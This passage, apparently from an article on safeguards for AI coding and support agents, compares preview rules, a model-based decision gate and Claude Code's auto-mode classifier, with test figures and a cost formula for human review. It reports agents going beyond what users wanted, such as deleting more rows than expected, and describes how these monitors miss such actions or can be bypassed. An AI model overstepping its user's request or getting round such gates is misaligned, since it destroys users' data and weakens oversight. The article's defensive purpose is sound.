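Stricter rules require a particular result from the earlier read. For example, Soteria lets an agent cancel a booking only after a check of the same flights has returned "true" for "no flights flown". A harness can apply the same idea to the shop's deletion by allowing it only if it removes exactly 120 customers and no orders, as long as the agent can't change the 120 to 180 after seeing the preview.

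With such a rule, nobody has to interpret the preview, but the rule covers only the facts that somebody thought to include. It could also pass a preview that is accurate but misleading, like the fast test on a small clone that persuaded one of PGAIBench's reviewers.

### A second model at the gate

Some conditions depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to a cancellation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a "decision gate" called JevAct for these cases. Before each call that changes something, ordinary code checks the facts in the tools' records, such as dates and amounts. A separate model then estimates the probability of "yes" for each prepared yes-or-no question about the conversation, and the gate counts the answer as "no" only if that probability is 5% or less. If the call fails a check, the gate returns it to the agent with the reasons.

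In a single round of 50 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 50% without the gate and 72% with it. The code checks alone brought it to 68%, so most of the gain came from checking facts that need no judgement. Sending back every change once without checking it left the result at 50%, so a forced pause without specific feedback didn't help GPT-4.1. However, gpt-oss-120b gained as much from this forced pause as from the full gate.

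In a larger test on the airline tasks, four of six models became more likely to solve a task in all three attempts, and two became less likely. All eight models tested on telephone support improved, but the main failure on those tasks was giving up too early, and the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

Two features limit what this gate could do for deletions. It returns a proposed change at most twice, then lets the next proposal through unchecked. This keeps an agent from getting stuck, but an irreversible deletion should go to a person instead. The questions also come from the company's policy, not the user's request, so they would not cover a detail like the shop employee's expectation of 120 accounts. Of 101 incorrect calls in a set of development examples, 42 failed none of these questions.

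### A gate that makes its own preview

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a model that judges each risky call. In the original design, this model received the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the tools' results, which Anthropic removed so that hostile text in a file or web page couldn't influence the decision. This also meant the model couldn't read a preview. In the shop, its input would have included the agent's SELECT before the DELETE, which looks careful, but not the 180 rows the SELECT returned.

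Anthropic has since closed this gap for one kind of command. Before `git reset --hard` or a similar command that could discard unsaved work, the gate receives the project's current Git status, which lists the changed files. The agent can't skip or rewrite this preview because the agent doesn't produce it. A harness could do the same for databases by counting the affected rows itself.

In an early test, the gate missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions flagged by its safety system, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.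 Users could choose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Stopping an agent for a review takes time, and it saves time only if the operation is wrong and the reviewer notices. If *p* is the chance that an operation is wrong, *c* the share of wrong operations that the reviewer catches, *L* the time lost to a mistake and *t* the time a review takes, the stop pays for itself when

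p × c × L > t

Suppose a wrong deletion takes 24 hours to repair and a review takes two minutes. If the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, reviewing saves time overall when more than one deletion in 360 is wrong. If the reviewer catches only 5%, more than one in 36 must be wrong, although someone who clicks through without reading also spends less than two minutes. If nobody can recover the data, the loss is much larger and even a rare mistake justifies the wait.

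Each needless stop can also lower *c* for the next one, so it matters which operations a harness stops. Only about 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's earlier sample appeared irreversible. If a harness stopped only those, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would need about four reviews, few enough for a person to read each preview properly. Irreversible calls are hard to pick out, however, and the gate that Waghmare and Sufi replayed would still have interrupted most harmless runs.

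Needless stops are less disruptive when the gate is automatic, because the agent can usually find another way without involving anyone. Auto mode in Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls, which is about two a day for an agent that makes 500 calls daily. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.
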